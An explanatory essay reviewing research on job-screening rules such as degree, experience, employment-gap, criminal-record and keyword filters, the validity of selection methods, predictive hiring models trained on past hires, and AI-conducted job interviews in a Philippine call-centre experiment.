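Requiring a bachelor's degree excludes about 62 percent of Americans, according to *Skills-Based Hiring* (Sigelman, Fuller and Martin, 2024), a study by Harvard Business School and the Burning Glass Institute, a labour-market research group. The requirement is obviously right for doctors and wrong for cashiers, but people disagree about jobs in between, such as construction manager or web developer, which people with and without degrees already do.

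The evidence about grades is better than the evidence about degrees. In *Making the grade?*, Van Iddekinge, Arnold and colleagues (2024) pooled 114 samples and found an average correlation of 0.21 between academic performance and job performance. The correlation was in the 0.30s and 0.40s for courses close to the later job. Grades therefore help somewhat in predicting job performance, especially when the subject is relevant. A rule that only requires a degree ignores both grades and subject, so it passes a weak graduate in an unrelated subject and rejects everyone who didn't finish a degree.

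An applicant's schooling can be informative even when the job hardly requires it. In *Criminal background and job performance* (2018), Minor, Persico and Weiss followed 10,699 sales and customer-service workers, mostly at US call centres. Employers were less likely to dismiss workers with some education beyond high school, though these workers did not stay longer overall.

Sigelman and his co-authors found that in jobs that had dropped the degree requirement, 58 percent of new hires without degrees were still there after two years, compared with 48 percent of those with degrees. Graduates may have left because they had more offers from elsewhere, so the difference doesn't show that they did the work less well. It does suggest that an employer worried about turnover has little reason to insist on a degree.

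### Years of experience

Work experience is a surprisingly poor basis for screening applicants. *A meta-analysis of the criterion-related validity of prehire work experience* (Van Iddekinge, Arnold and colleagues, 2019) combined 81 samples of workers and found that experience before hiring correlated 0.06 with job performance, 0.11 with performance in training and 0.00 with turnover. Even experience in a relevant task, job or occupation correlated only 0.07 with job performance. There were two partial exceptions, both from small groups of studies. Experience predicted performance somewhat better when people had just started, and experience with particular tasks predicted performance in training.

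A likely reason is that people learn different amounts in the same number of years. One claims handler may have spent six years on increasingly difficult cases, while another handled the same kind of case throughout. Beginners also catch up, which would explain why experience matters most at the start.

But in nearly all research on this question, researchers can only measure the performance of people who were hired. An employer that prefers experience will usually hire a beginner only if the beginner is impressive in some other way. The beginners in the data are therefore better than beginners in general, which makes experience look less useful than it would among all applicants. The correlation of 0.06 describes differences among people whom employers already thought fit to hire, so it doesn't show that untrained people could do a job such as surgery.

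In Florida State University's *Work experience poor predictor of future job performance* (2019), Van Iddekinge advises employers to keep considering experience but measure it better. The insurer, for example, might ask whether an applicant has ever worked out why a bill doesn't match a treatment record. The clerk has probably done this for six years, but a requirement of "three years in insurance" would not reveal it.

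### Gaps in employment

In *Hidden Workers*, 48 percent of the employers that used software to rank or filter middle-skill applicants filtered out anyone with an employment gap of more than six months. The filter applies whether the reason was a difficult pregnancy, a husband's illness or something more worrying to an employer, and recruiters never see the rejected applications.

Employers believe that people with recent experience have better skills. Recruiters also associate long unemployment with low motivation, and many assume that other employers have already turned the applicant down for good reason. IZA, an institute of labour economics, calls this assumption "rational herding". It makes some sense if the earlier employers assessed the applicant carefully. But if they rejected her automatically because of an employment gap, their rejections provide no information about her. Each one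 still lengthens the gap and makes the next rejection more likely.

There is little direct evidence on how well people screened out for long unemployment would do the job. The one relevant comparison is old and comes from Evolv, which had a commercial interest because it helped large firms assess hourly workers. Bloomberg News' *Long-term jobless are strong hires* (2014) reported Evolv's analysis of almost 20,000 entry-level call-centre agents at six employers. It found no statistically significant difference in performance between agents who had not held a full-time job in at least five years and the rest. A large difference would probably have shown up among so many agents, unless very few of them had been out of work that long. The result may not apply to jobs where knowledge goes out of date. The agents without recent jobs had also all been hired, so they may not be typical of the people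 screening rules reject.

The evidence conflicts on whether people who change jobs often are more likely to leave. Van Iddekinge, who found no link between earlier experience and leaving, told Florida State University that employers are mistaken to mark down such applicants. Minor and colleagues found a modest link in the call centres they studied. Each additional job of under six months in the previous five years went with a stay about 8 days shorter, when the average was 169 days. People with steadier histories were also less likely to be dismissed. An employer could reasonably take off a point or two for an unsteady history, but a difference of 8 days per short job is too small to justify rejecting an applicant outright.

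### Criminal records

The same call-centre data, unusually, include whether each worker had a criminal record. Workers with a record stayed about 19 days longer and were less likely to quit, after adjusting for employer, location and type of job. Minor and colleagues put the cost of replacing a worker at $4,000 and estimate that the longer stays saved employers about 2.5 percent of wages. They suggest that these workers had fewer other offers, or felt loyal to an employer who had given them a chance.

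A criminal record predicted dismissal for misconduct in sales jobs but not in customer service. IZA's *Individuals with criminal records may stay in their jobs longer* (2018), a summary of the study, reports that salespeople with a record had a 34 percent higher chance of misconduct. Even so, the researchers estimated that hiring a salesperson with a record added about $43 in expected theft and saved $746 in turnover costs.

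This result may not hold for everyone with a conviction. Roughly 20 percent of applicants were hired, and those with records were about 4 percentage points less likely to be hired than similar applicants without one, so those hired were probably better than the average applicant with a record. Minor and colleagues expect that quality, and with it the saving, might drop if employers hired many more. The $43 is also an average for call centres, and a bank that gives a new employee access to customers' accounts has more to lose.

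The type of offence may also matter, in ways employers wouldn't expect. Minor and colleagues describe a study of the US military in which people with felony records were more attached to the job than others and did better on some measures, while those with lesser offences did worse. A yes-or-no question about criminal records doesn't distinguish between these groups. An insurer has good reason to reject someone convicted of fraud, but that reason doesn't apply to someone convicted over a fight at 19.

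### Keywords

The type of filter the insurer uses has had one large test, in a closely related industry. Shafiq (2026), in *Decision Traces*, linked the application records of 10,765 sales agents, hired by a large US insurer between 2022 and 2025, to their later results. Agents counted as successful if they reached a certain level of sales, and there was enough information to judge 10,362 of them.

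A program extracted 8,181 skills from the agents' profiles, and 3,597 of these appeared often enough to test. With so many tests, around 180 skills would pass the usual 5 percent standard by luck, so Shafiq used a much stricter standard that accounts for the number of tests. By that standard, no skill predicted better results and 30 predicted worse ones.

Terms for insurance experience were also a poor guide to success. Of the agents whose profiles included them, 28.0 percent reached the sales level, compared with 33.7 percent of those whose profiles didn't. Agents whose profiles mentioned a licence also did worse (24.9 percent against 33.1 percent), and terms for finance made no difference. More than four-fifths of successful agents had no keyword for insurance experience, so a filter that required one would have rejected roughly 2,800 people who went on to succeed. A larger share of the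 agents selected would have reached the sales level if the company had picked them from this group by lottery than if it had used the filter.

Shafiq suggests that agents with insurance experience may have done worse because they are harder to coach, but the company's hiring decisions could also explain the result. The study covered only people the company had hired. Its recruiting team said it had required insurance experience for years, yet only 20.6 percent of the agents had the keyword. Either the program missed a lot of experience, or managers made many exceptions. If they made exceptions for people who impressed them, this alone could explain why agents without the keyword did better. The study shows that the keyword was useless for telling these hires apart, but it can't show how the rejected applicants would have done.

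The evidence is also limited because it comes from one insurer and the data are not public. Shafiq founded and runs the company that sells a rival screening method, a score for qualities such as resilience and teamwork. To Shafiq's credit, the paper reports that this score did poorly, so the paper is much better evidence against keywords than for the score. In pairs of one successful and one unsuccessful agent from the years before managers could see the score, it ranked the successful agent higher only 51.8 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. A model that used the keywords and the source of the application did so 55.8 percent of the time.

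Agents with long lists of skills also did worse. Of those with more than 50 skills on their profiles, 22.7 percent reached the sales level, compared with 36.1 percent of those with ten or fewer. Some may have padded their résumés to get past filters, and AI now makes padding easier. Changes over the years in how the program extracted skills might explain part of the difference.

### What predicts performance better

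The standard summary of whether other selection methods do better than the usual criteria is *Revisiting meta-analytic estimates of validity in personnel selection* (Sackett, Zhang and colleagues, 2022), which recalculated the validity of most common methods. The figures below come from its follow-up, *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings* (2023), with one later update. The last column gives the validity that a method should exceed in about nine settings out of ten.

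| Method | Average validity | Exceeded in 9 of 10 settings |
|---|---|---|
| Structured interview (same job-related questions and scoring for everyone) | 0.42 | 0.18 |
| Test of job knowledge | 0.40 | 0.23 |
| Background questionnaire scored from data on past performance | 0.38 | 0.26 |
| Work sample (the applicant does a piece of the job) | 0.33 | 0.21 |
| Test of general mental ability | 0.31 (0.23 in studies since 2000) | 0.13 |
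| Questionnaire on conscientiousness | 0.21 | 0.02 |
| Unstructured interview | 0.19 | −0.01 |
| Years of experience | 0.07 | −0.07 |

Many of these numbers are lower than those in older textbooks. People a firm has already hired differ less from one another than applicants do, which lowers any correlation measured among them. Researchers therefore adjust the figure upwards. Sackett and colleagues found that earlier summaries had applied large adjustments to many studies that needed little or none. Critics reply that the adjustment can still matter in such studies. If they are right, the true values are higher, particularly for ability tests. Years of experience would still be a weak predictor, since even the old estimate was only 0.18.

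Employers ask for experience largely in the hope that it brings knowledge, but the figure for years of experience is 0.07, compared with 0.40 for job knowledge. Testing for the knowledge is apparently much better. The background questionnaire covers the same sort of facts as a screening rule, but somebody has checked each answer against the performance of earlier employees, and the answers add up to a score. Facts about a person's past can predict performance quite well if an employer finds out which ones matter and by how much.

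The argument for crude rules is that they cost almost nothing. No insurer will hold 1,000 structured interviews. Job knowledge tests and work samples suit people who already know the work, so they don't fit entry-level jobs that provide training, and a scored questionnaire needs data on many past employees. For a first screening of 1,000 people, the practical alternative to a crude rule is often a standard test.

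That may still be worthwhile. On the earlier assumptions, ranking applicants by an ability test with a validity of 0.23 instead of by years of experience would be worth about $77,000 a year to the insurer, or $77 for each of the 1,000 applicants. But this gain depends on ranking people by their scores. Sackett and colleagues warn that using an ability test only as a screening rule with a very low minimum score gives up much of the possible gain.

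### What a list of requirements leaves out

The common screening rules don't directly measure whether someone will work hard, get on with colleagues or learn quickly. The evidence that these qualities matter is decent, but weaker than people tend to assume.

The closest thing to motivation that researchers measure is conscientiousness, which means being careful, reliable and hard-working. Its validity is 0.21, or 0.25 if the questions are specifically about behaviour at work. That is modest, but about three times the figure for years of experience. For teamwork, questionnaires on agreeableness have a validity of only 0.10, or 0.19 if the questions are about work. Teamwork probably matters more than that in jobs that depend on it, and it may be one reason ability tests predict performance less well than they used to. Being clever doesn't make someone cooperative, and recent research counts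 cooperation as part of performance more often than the old studies of factory jobs did.

The evidence is strongest for the ability to learn. Sackett and colleagues note that ability tests have long been very good predictors of success in training, although nobody has yet recalculated those figures with the new method. Academic performance also has a correlation of 0.34 with performance in training. The ability to learn matters a lot for someone like the clerk, who understands bills but would have to learn the insurer's policies and systems. If she learns quickly, she will make up for her lack of insurance experience in a few weeks.

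Screening rules about work history can mistake motivated applicants for unmotivated ones. Employers reject people with long gaps partly because they doubt their motivation. But in the *Hidden Workers* survey, the long-term unemployed who had applied for any jobs had applied for an average of 44 in five years, more than any other group, and had received an average of 1.2 full-time offers. They applied so often partly because nobody hired them, so the number doesn't prove unusual drive, but it is hard to call someone who sends a 44th application unmotivated.

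### Does dropping a rule change who is hired?

If degree requirements keep out capable people, dropping them should let more of those people in. Many large American employers have announced that they no longer require degrees, a change usually called skills-based hiring. Sigelman and colleagues found about 11,300 large-firm jobs whose advertisements dropped the degree requirement in 2014 or later, and used online career histories to compare the people hired before and after the change.

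In jobs that dropped the degree requirement, the share of new hires without a degree rose by about 3.5 percentage points. Only 3.6 percent of the jobs tracked had dropped it, so the change opened up an estimated 97,000 jobs a year to people without degrees, fewer than 1 in 700 hires nationally. Nearly all of the increase came from 37 percent of the firms, including Walmart and Apple. At 45 percent of the firms, including Bank of America and Oracle, hiring hardly changed. The other 18 percent hired more people without degrees for a while, then went back to their old pattern.

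Part of the explanation is that the requirement was never as strict as it looked. Even before the change, fewer than six in ten of the people hired for these jobs had a degree, according to their online profiles. Removing the requirement from an advertisement can't do much if managers already often ignored it. The study also looked at advertisements, not software settings, so it doesn't show what happens when an employer switches off an automatic rejection. That could well have a larger effect, because managers can't make exceptions for applicants they never see.

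The other part is that managers still have to choose. An insurer that drops its degree rule still has 20 posts to fill and 980 people to reject. If managers have only résumés to go on, a degree remains an easy way to decide between two applicants, and it makes the choice easier to defend if the new employee turns out badly. Sigelman and colleagues think this is why so many firms go back to preferring degrees.

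Fuller and colleagues recommend that employers stop filtering people out for what they lack and search instead for a short list of skills the job needs. Shortening the list of requirements is good advice, and it reduces the stacking problem. Searching for skills by keyword is less convincing, because the 3,597 keywords predicted little at the one insurer that tested them. The billing clerk would fail a search for "claims handling", just as she failed the old filter. She would do better if the insurer gave everyone legally able to do the job a short test, such as finding the errors in a sample claim, and counted degrees and experience for a few points each.

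## Do models trained on past hires choose better than recruiters?

A model trained on past hires could use their results to determine whether hospital billing counts as relevant experience, so the insurer wouldn't have to guess when listing its requirements. In the best experiment so far, such a model found good software engineers whom professional screeners would have rejected. But most employers keep better records of their hiring decisions than of how well their employees work, which limits what a model can learn.

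### How to build one

The employer first chooses an outcome to predict, such as whether a new claims handler reaches a certain standard within a year. It then gathers past cases with known outcomes and turns each application into a row of numbers, such as 1 for a degree or 0 for none, and the number of previous jobs. *Bias and Productivity in Humans and Algorithms* (Cowgill, 2020) describes a large company that also counted the words on each résumé, so that "served" and "directed" became variables alongside colleges and former employers. This produced over a million variables per application.

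Next, a program fits the model by finding the weights that best reproduce the known outcomes. Among a million variables, many will match the outcomes by chance. One common remedy, LASSO, penalises large weights and sets most weights to zero. The developers then test the model on applications that weren't used to fit it. A standard measure is how often the model ranks a success above a failure. The model that Li, Raymond and Bergman built for a Fortune 500 company in *Hiring as Exploration* (2020) did so 64 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

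Finally, the model scores new applicants and the employer sets a cut-off. The company in Cowgill's study set it at a 10 percent estimated chance of a job offer, partly because its staff had limited time for interviews. About 800 of some 40,000 applicants scored that high.

### Predicting approval instead of performance

The easiest outcome to collect is whether a recruiter accepted the applicant. The applicant tracking system records this for every application, while performance records are kept in another database, if they exist at all. Shafiq notes that hiring software typically analyses résumés without linking them to later performance. A model trained on recruiters' decisions predicts what recruiters will do. If the insurer's recruiters have always turned down billing clerks, the model will give the clerk a low score, and it will look accurate when the insurer tests it against past decisions.

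Some developers make a less obvious version of this mistake when they try to predict who will be hired but count everyone the recruiters never interviewed as a failure. An applicant who would have impressed the interviewers then looks the same in the data as one who interviewed badly. Li and colleagues avoided this by training their model only on people the company had interviewed. But the model still predicted whether the company would hire someone, which depends on managers' opinions. They had little else to use, since only 296 of the nearly 49,000 applicants in their training data had ratings of their work.

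### Errors that nobody corrects

Even an employer that records performance has no results for the people it rejected. Researchers call this the selective labels problem.

Suppose half of applicants with insurance experience would become good claims handlers, and 60 percent of billing clerks would. The insurer has hired plenty of people with insurance experience, so its model estimates their success rate about right. But it has hired only three billing clerks, and there is a 35 percent chance that no more than one of them did well. In that case, the model would estimate the success rate of billing clerks at 33 percent or less, and the insurer would stop hiring them. It would then get no new data to correct the estimate, and would keep getting about 10 good handlers in every 20 hires when it could have had 12.

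If all three clerks had done well, the model would have overrated billing clerks instead. The insurer would have hired more of them, and the estimate would soon have fallen towards 60 percent. So the insurer tends to discover when its model overrates a type of applicant, but not when it underrates one. Waiting for more data doesn't help, because each year only adds another 20 people with insurance experience.

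### A coin toss between the model and the screeners

The model in Cowgill's experiment seemed likely to repeat the screeners' mistakes. The company trained it on four years of applications for software engineering jobs. Applications that led to a job offer counted as successes and all others counted as failures, even those that screeners had rejected after only glancing at the résumé.

The company randomly assigned each of the roughly 800 applicants above the cut-off to one of two groups. Half got an interview automatically, and the other half went to the human screeners as usual, along with everyone below the cut-off. Neither the screeners nor the interviewers knew about the experiment, and the database showed the automatic choices as if a screener had made them. The company made an offer to everyone who passed the interviews, because it wanted as many good engineers as it could find.

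When the screeners decided, they interviewed about 50 of every 100 applicants the model chose. When the model's choices were given interviews automatically, about 80 were interviewed, and most of the other 20 had withdrawn. The screeners would have rejected the extra 30, usually for a lack of qualifications. About 11 of those 30 passed, a rate of 37 percent, calculated by dividing the extra passes by the extra interviews. This group was 14 percent more likely to pass than applicants whom both the model and the screeners had approved. They also accepted about 87 percent of their offers and were less likely to have competing ones, which suggests that other companies had overlooked them too.

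These engineers also did more once hired, which is evidence beyond an interviewer's opinion. They added or deleted more lines of code per day, by 0.2 to 0.4 standard deviations. At the insurer's $10,000 per standard deviation, that would be worth $2,000 to $4,000 a year for each hire. Lines of code are a crude measure, because a good programmer may need fewer of them, but colleagues reviewed all code at the company, which makes padding harder.

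The gains came from the kinds of applicants that ordinary screening rules exclude, including those from less prestigious colleges and those with no referral, no previous job or no experience at a competitor. A model can help these applicants even if it marks them down, as long as human screeners mark them down more. Interviewers rated the model's choices higher for leadership and cultural fit, which people usually consider matters for human judgment, but no higher for general aptitude.

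Cowgill also found that a simple formula with a few variables could recover 70 to 90 percent of the benefit. This fits Dawes's findings on crude formulas, although Cowgill thinks the large model may be needed to find the right weights. The 2020 paper is an unfinished draft, missing some of the comparison figures. An earlier version dates from 2017, so the software is now at least nine years old.

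### How a model can outdo the people it learned from

Cowgill's explanation is that the screeners were inconsistent. Suppose a recruiter repeatedly has to choose between a conventional applicant, with a 30 percent chance of passing the interview, and an unconventional one, with a 60 percent chance. The recruiter prefers conventional people, but on some days picks the unconventional one for no good reason. Let q be the share of such days. If the training data count everyone without an offer as a failure, the model's scores approach these values:

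unconventional applicant = q × 0.60

conventional applicant = (1 − q) × 0.30

The model then picks whichever type has the higher score, every time.

| How often the recruiter picks the unconventional applicant | Recruiter's pass rate | Model's choice | Model's pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 30% | Conventional | 30% |
| 20% of the time | 36% | Conventional | 30% |
| 40% of the time | 42% | Unconventional | 60% |

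If a recruiter always picks conventional applicants, the model copies the prejudice because it has no other hires to learn from. If the recruiter occasionally picks unconventional applicants, the model does worse than the recruiter because it removes these lucky exceptions. The model does better than the recruiter once the recruiter picks unconventional applicants more than a third of the time. This threshold falls as the difference in quality between the two groups grows. If conventional applicants had only a 10 percent chance of passing, the threshold would be one unconventional choice in seven.

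The inconsistency that makes recruiters less accurate therefore also creates accidental experiments that a model can learn from. As a result, close agreement with past decisions is weak evidence that a model chooses well. Cowgill shows that the models with the most room to correct a bias fit past decisions fairly poorly, while a model that matches them almost perfectly may have learned only to imitate recruiters.

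The theory assumes that the exceptions are random, that the recruiter has no useful information beyond what is in the data, and that interviews are reasonably fair. If interviewers mark unconventional people down heavily enough, inconsistency among screeners will not reveal how good those people are.

An employer that lets the model make every choice loses the accidental experiments that occur when recruiters hire people the model would not have chosen. Next year's training data will contain only people the model selected, so the employer has to deliberately hire some applicants the model would reject to learn how they perform.

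### Interviewing people to learn about them

Li and colleagues worked out how a company could do this. They had 88,666 applications made between January 2016 and April 2019 for jobs in consulting, financial analysis and data science. The company's recruiters rejected 95 percent of applicants on their résumés, and only about 10 percent of those interviewed were hired.

The economists trained two models on the applications from before 2018 and tested them on the rest. A purely predictive model chose the applicants with the highest estimated chance of being hired if interviewed. An exploring model added a bonus for unfamiliar types of applicant:

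score = estimated chance of being hired + 1.96 × bonus

bonus = √[(x − x̄)′ V⁻¹ (x − x̄)]

Here x is the list of numbers describing the applicant and x̄ is the average list. V is the sum of (xⱼ − x̄)(xⱼ − x̄)′ over the past cases j, so it measures how much those cases varied. An applicant gets a large bonus for differing from the average in ways that past cases seldom did. The factor 1.96 makes the score roughly the top of a 95 percent confidence range, so the score reflects how good the applicant might plausibly be.

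With a single characteristic, the bonus is the applicant's distance from the average divided by the square root of the summed squared distances in past cases. Suppose the insurer has 1,000 past interviews, 40 of them with people from hospital billing. The clerk's estimated chance is 0.10 and her bonus term is 0.30, for a score of 0.40. An applicant from another insurer has an estimated chance of 0.30 and a bonus term of 0.01, for a score of 0.31, so the clerk gets the interview. After 200 more interviews with billing clerks, her bonus term would fall to 0.11. If those interviews went badly and her estimated chance is still 0.10, the exploring model will rank the other applicant higher. If they went well, a higher estimated chance will make up for the smaller bonus.

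Both models did much better than the recruiters, but they chose very different people:

| Who chose the interviewees | Share eventually hired | Share Black or Hispanic |
|---|---|---|
| Recruiters | 10% | 9.4% |
| Predictive model | 32% (estimate) | 4.2% |
| Exploring model | 27% (estimate) | 24.3% |

The predictive model favoured groups with a proven record at the company. The exploring model more than doubled the share of Black and Hispanic interviewees compared with the recruiters, with a small loss of hires. Some of this increase remained without data on race, ethnicity and gender, when the share was still 14 percent. A predictive model with a quota to match the make-up of the applicants did worse, and only about 10 percent of its choices would have been hired. The quota forced it to pick a fixed number from each group even when that group's current applicants were weak.

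The hiring rates for the models are estimates because the company never interviewed many of the applicants they chose. Li and colleagues filled the gaps with the results of similar applicants who had been interviewed. This would overstate the models' hiring rates if recruiters had spotted weaknesses that the data left out. But the recruiters never met the applicants. The company also assigned applications to recruiters at random, and some recruiters were much stricter than others. If recruiters could spot quality that the data left out, the strict ones' choices should have done better in interviews, and they didn't.

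A comparison limited to applicants who were interviewed gave a similar result. Where the predictive model and the recruiters' usual preferences differed, the company hired 17 to 20 percent of the applicants the model rated higher and 5 to 8 percent of those the recruiters would usually prefer.

How much exploration would gain over several years is less clear. The predictive model's results seemed to decline during the 16-month test until the two models were level, but the estimates were too noisy to be sure. In a simulation where one group of applicants steadily improved, the exploring model detected the change sooner. Neither model was used in live hiring, and each could learn only from the applicants it selected whom recruiters had also interviewed. For example, if recruiters had interviewed only the best 5 of 50 theatre graduates, the exploring model would have overestimated theatre graduates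 as a group.

Exploring is cheap at this stage because a wrong choice wastes only an interview. In the University of Florida's *To hire the right job candidate*, Heng Xu and Nan Zhang point out that many screening models select applicants as if they would be hired without an interview, and so pass over anyone who might be either very strong or very weak. Suppose one applicant would certainly be worth $5,000 a year more than an average hire, while another is equally likely to be worth $15,000 more or $15,000 less. An employer that hires without an interview should take the safe applicant. But if an interview would show which kind of hire the risky applicant is, and the safe one would still be available afterwards, the employer can interview the risky one and hire whichever is better, for an average gain of $10,000 a year over an average hire. Xu and Zhang adapted a model to allow for the later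 interview, and in a test on data from almost 8,000 employees it cut interviewing costs by 11 percent.

An employer that also removes the interview can try out an unfamiliar type of applicant only by hiring one. This gives it a stronger reason to choose familiar types, so a fully automated process will probably reject more people like the clerk by mistake.

### Asking about patience and risk

Another way to improve a model is to collect better information about applicants. Dargnies, Hakimov and Kübler (2025), in *Behavioral Measures Improve AI Hiring*, tried this with loan officers in microfinance, who make small loans to people whom banks often turn away. They used a random forest, which combines the predictions of many decision trees, each a series of simple splits such as "under 30 or not". The model predicted whether an officer would qualify for a bonus in the first year, which is a measure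 of job performance rather than a recruiter's approval.

With only the firm's demographic data, the model made correct predictions for 65.1 percent of the officers it had not trained on, according to *Improving AI Hiring*, a summary from the research centre that published the paper. Adding measures of behaviour and personality raised this to 69.7 percent, or about one more correct prediction for every 22 officers. The three most useful measures were how much officers said they disliked risk, how patient they said they were, and how confident they were in their answers to a reasoning test. Survey questions could replace tasks with real money at stake, so the information is cheap to collect.

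Job applicants have more reason than employees to give flattering answers. The researchers therefore ran an experiment, registered beforehand in *Finding the best employees* (2021), in which the firm hired some people by its usual procedure and others on the algorithm's recommendation. Applicants did make some answers more flattering, for example by claiming to be less prone to worry, but the model still predicted who would earn a bonus.

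Dargnies and colleagues call hiring by algorithm "marginally more efficient" than hiring by managers. The algorithm's hires were significantly more likely to earn a bonus when the researchers counted only people still employed when bonuses were decided. This result calls for caution because a selection method looks better on this measure if its weakest hires leave early.

### How much of the recruiter's job did the models do?

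The loan-officer experiment comes closest to replacing the people who choose. In the other two studies, the models took over only the recruiters' task of choosing whom to interview based on résumés. Employees still held the interviews and decided on the offers.

Cowgill's model had even less power, because it could grant an interview but not refuse one. About 30 percent of the company's hires from this pool came from the roughly 800 applicants above the model's cut-off. Human screeners found the rest among the 39,000 applicants below it. If the company had interviewed only people above the cut-off, it would have lost most of its new engineers. A lower cut-off would have kept more of them, but the experiment can't show how well the model chooses among low scorers. It does show that a model can find good people whom recruiters miss. This is a strong argument for using a model to pick extra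 applicants to interview, but a much weaker one for letting it reject applicants.

Among the applicants the model approved, screeners' ratings predicted interview results to some extent, but added nothing once Cowgill took the model's score into account. Screeners also tended to defer to the model. Those who knew its choice agreed with it for 85 percent of the applicants who hadn't withdrawn, compared with 60 percent for those who didn't know.

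These systems are also old. Cowgill's dates from 2017 or earlier, the data behind *Hiring as Exploration* end in 2019, and Dargnies and colleagues registered their experiment in 2021. None used a large language model, which could read a résumé without reducing it to a list of traits or word counts. Better reading wouldn't solve the selective labels problem, though, because the employer would still have no work records for the people it never hired.

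Newer studies of software in use often don't measure the quality of hires. Zhao and Wei describe a 2026 study of a tool that recommends candidates to recruiters at the job site Jobindex. The study covered 17 months and 41,390 jobs, but it measured whether recruiters adopted the tool, kept using it and completed their tasks. A registered trial, *AI Integration in Hiring*, would be much more informative because it is designed to compare human and AI scores for résumés and then follow up on the new hires after 3, 6 and 12 months.

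A small employer also can't build a model like these from its own records. Cowgill's company had several hundred thousand past applications, and Li and colleagues trained their model on 2,617 interviewed applicants. With 20 hires a year, the insurer would need about 130 years to collect 2,617 results. It could buy a model trained on other companies' employees, but it would have to trust that what predicts success at those companies also predicts success in handling claims.

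Some of the newest field research is about interview answers rather than résumés. *A Brave New World of Hiring* (Avery, Ip and colleagues, 2026) reports a field experiment on interviews where applicants submit answers online without an interviewer, and on the use of AI to assess those answers.

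## Can an automated interview find what a résumé does not show?

In an interview, the billing clerk could explain how she works out why a bill doesn't match a treatment record, a skill her résumé may not mention. But an insurer with 1,000 applicants can't afford to have its staff talk to all of them, so it first rejects most of them based on their résumés. Software can interview applicants cheaply enough to include everyone. Structured interviews, which predict performance fairly well when people conduct them, could then come at the start of hiring. The benefit depends on what the software finds out and how many applicants are willing to take part.

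### Two kinds of automated interview

In an AI interview, the applicant has a conversation with a program. *Voice AI in Firms* (Jabarian and Henkel, 2025) describes three systems that work in a loop. Speech recognition turns the applicant's words into text, a large language model writes the next question or reply, and a text-to-speech program reads it aloud. The model follows a topic guide but can ask follow-up questions. Background noise or an unfamiliar accent can cause transcription errors, and a long pause before each reply breaks the flow of the conversation.

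In a one-way interview, the applicant records answers to fixed questions with no live interviewer. On the platform that Avery and colleagues studied, applicants get five questions, such as one about a time they set themselves a difficult goal. They have a minute to practise each answer and up to two minutes to record it. Either recruiters or software can score the recordings. The software transcribes the answers, extracts features from the text and gives a score from 0 to 5, ignoring faces and voices. The company trained the scoring model on more than 125,000 interviews, each rated by two or three experts.

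If the clerk says only that she "sorted out billing problems", an AI interviewer can ask how she did it. In a one-way interview, the employer has to judge her on the vague answer. But everyone in a one-way interview gets the same questions, which makes the answers easier to compare. Zhao and Wei warn that an AI interviewer can be fluent while asking irrelevant questions, or can reward a way of speaking that has nothing to do with the job.

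### Call-centre jobs in the Philippines

The largest experiment took place at PSG Global Solutions, a company that recruits staff for other firms. Jabarian and Henkel registered the design as *Voice AI and Job Interviews* (2025) just before the experiment began. Between March and June 2025, the company received 70,884 applications for entry-level customer-service jobs in the Philippines that paid about $280 to $435 a month. The researchers randomly assigned the 67,056 eligible applications to three groups. A recruiter was to interview 13,557 of the applicants, an AI was to interview 40,103, and the other 13,396 could choose between the two.

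The AI used the same interview guide as the recruiters, with up to 14 topics, from shift work to career goals, and it told applicants at the start that it was an AI. It only collected information. After the interview, applicants took a test of English and reasoning, and a recruiter reviewed the interview and test results and decided whether to make an offer.

| Share of all applicants in the group | Human interviewer | AI interviewer |
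|---|---|---|
| Received an offer | 8.70% | 9.73% |
| Started the job | 5.63% | 6.62% |
| Still employed after one month | 4.62% | 5.42% |

These are increases of 12, 18 and 17 percent, and with so many applicants, they are very unlikely to be due to chance. For every 10,000 applicants, the AI interviews led to 103 more offers and 80 more employees who stayed at least a month. In a survey, 61 percent of the firm's recruiters predicted that the AI's interviews would be worse than their own, and only 15 percent predicted more offers.

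The AI interviews seem to have helped the firm find more people of the same quality, rather than people who stayed longer. Recruiters may have made more offers because they were less strict about interviews they hadn't held themselves, and they did give the AI's interviews slightly higher marks, an average of 2.01 out of 3 compared with 1.90. But if they had only lowered their standards, the extra hires should have been worse and left sooner. Among the people who started work, about 82 percent stayed for a month in both groups. The revised *Voice AI in Firms* (Jabarian and Henkel, 2026) supports this reading, reporting higher job starts and retention with no decline in the productivity of the people hired.

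The transcripts suggest that recruiters had more information from the AI's interviews because these covered more topics, a median of nine compared with five in the recruiters' own interviews. This is partly because recruiters ended about 25 percent of their interviews early when an applicant failed a requirement, for example by living too far away. The AI did so in 7 percent. Stopping early saves time, but it leaves little information about an applicant who might have suited another job.

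In the 2026 version, Jabarian and Henkel argue that the AI's main advantage is consistency. When dozens of recruiters each interview in their own way, some of the differences between applicants' transcripts come from the recruiters, not the applicants. Inconsistency makes recruiters less accurate when they judge applicants, and this experiment suggests that it also makes them somewhat less accurate when they collect the information.

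About 7 percent of the AI's interviews failed for technical reasons, and in 5 percent the applicant refused to talk to an AI. The figures in the table include these applicants, and the AI group still did better.

A month is a short test, even in an industry where many people leave quickly. The jobs also suit the technology unusually well, since most of the work is talking to strangers and the interviews already followed a guide. In *Does AI Beat Humans at Recruiting?*, an article from the University of Chicago's Booth School of Business, Jabarian similarly says that voice AI in its current form is probably best for high-volume, structured roles.

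Jabarian also has a tie to PSG, which supplied the data but had no role in the analysis. In August 2025, after the study, he became the company's unpaid Chief AI Economist and renewed a research partnership with it for five years. Random assignment and a registered plan leave little room for this tie to affect the main result, but the result would be more convincing if independent researchers replicated it at another firm.

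### What the employer saves

Jabarian and Henkel estimate how many interviews an employer must hold before the AI pays for itself:

break-even number of interviews = fixed cost ÷ (human cost per interview − AI cost per interview)

They assume that setting up the system costs $10,000. In a low-wage country such as the Philippines, they put a recruiter's interview at $2.48 and the AI's at $1.30. The employer then saves $1.18 per interview and breaks even after about 8,475 interviews. PSG would reach that number within months, but the insurer, with 1,000 applicants a year, would need more than eight years. In a high-wage country, where they put the recruiter's interview at $6.37, the insurer would need about two years. If the AI's interview costs $3.03 and the recruiter's $2.48, the employer never recovers the setup cost.

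These costs are rough estimates and do not come from the firm's accounts. The formula leaves out any extra time recruiters spend reviewing interviews they did not conduct. It also omits the value of additional good hires, which could easily exceed a saving of a dollar or two per interview.

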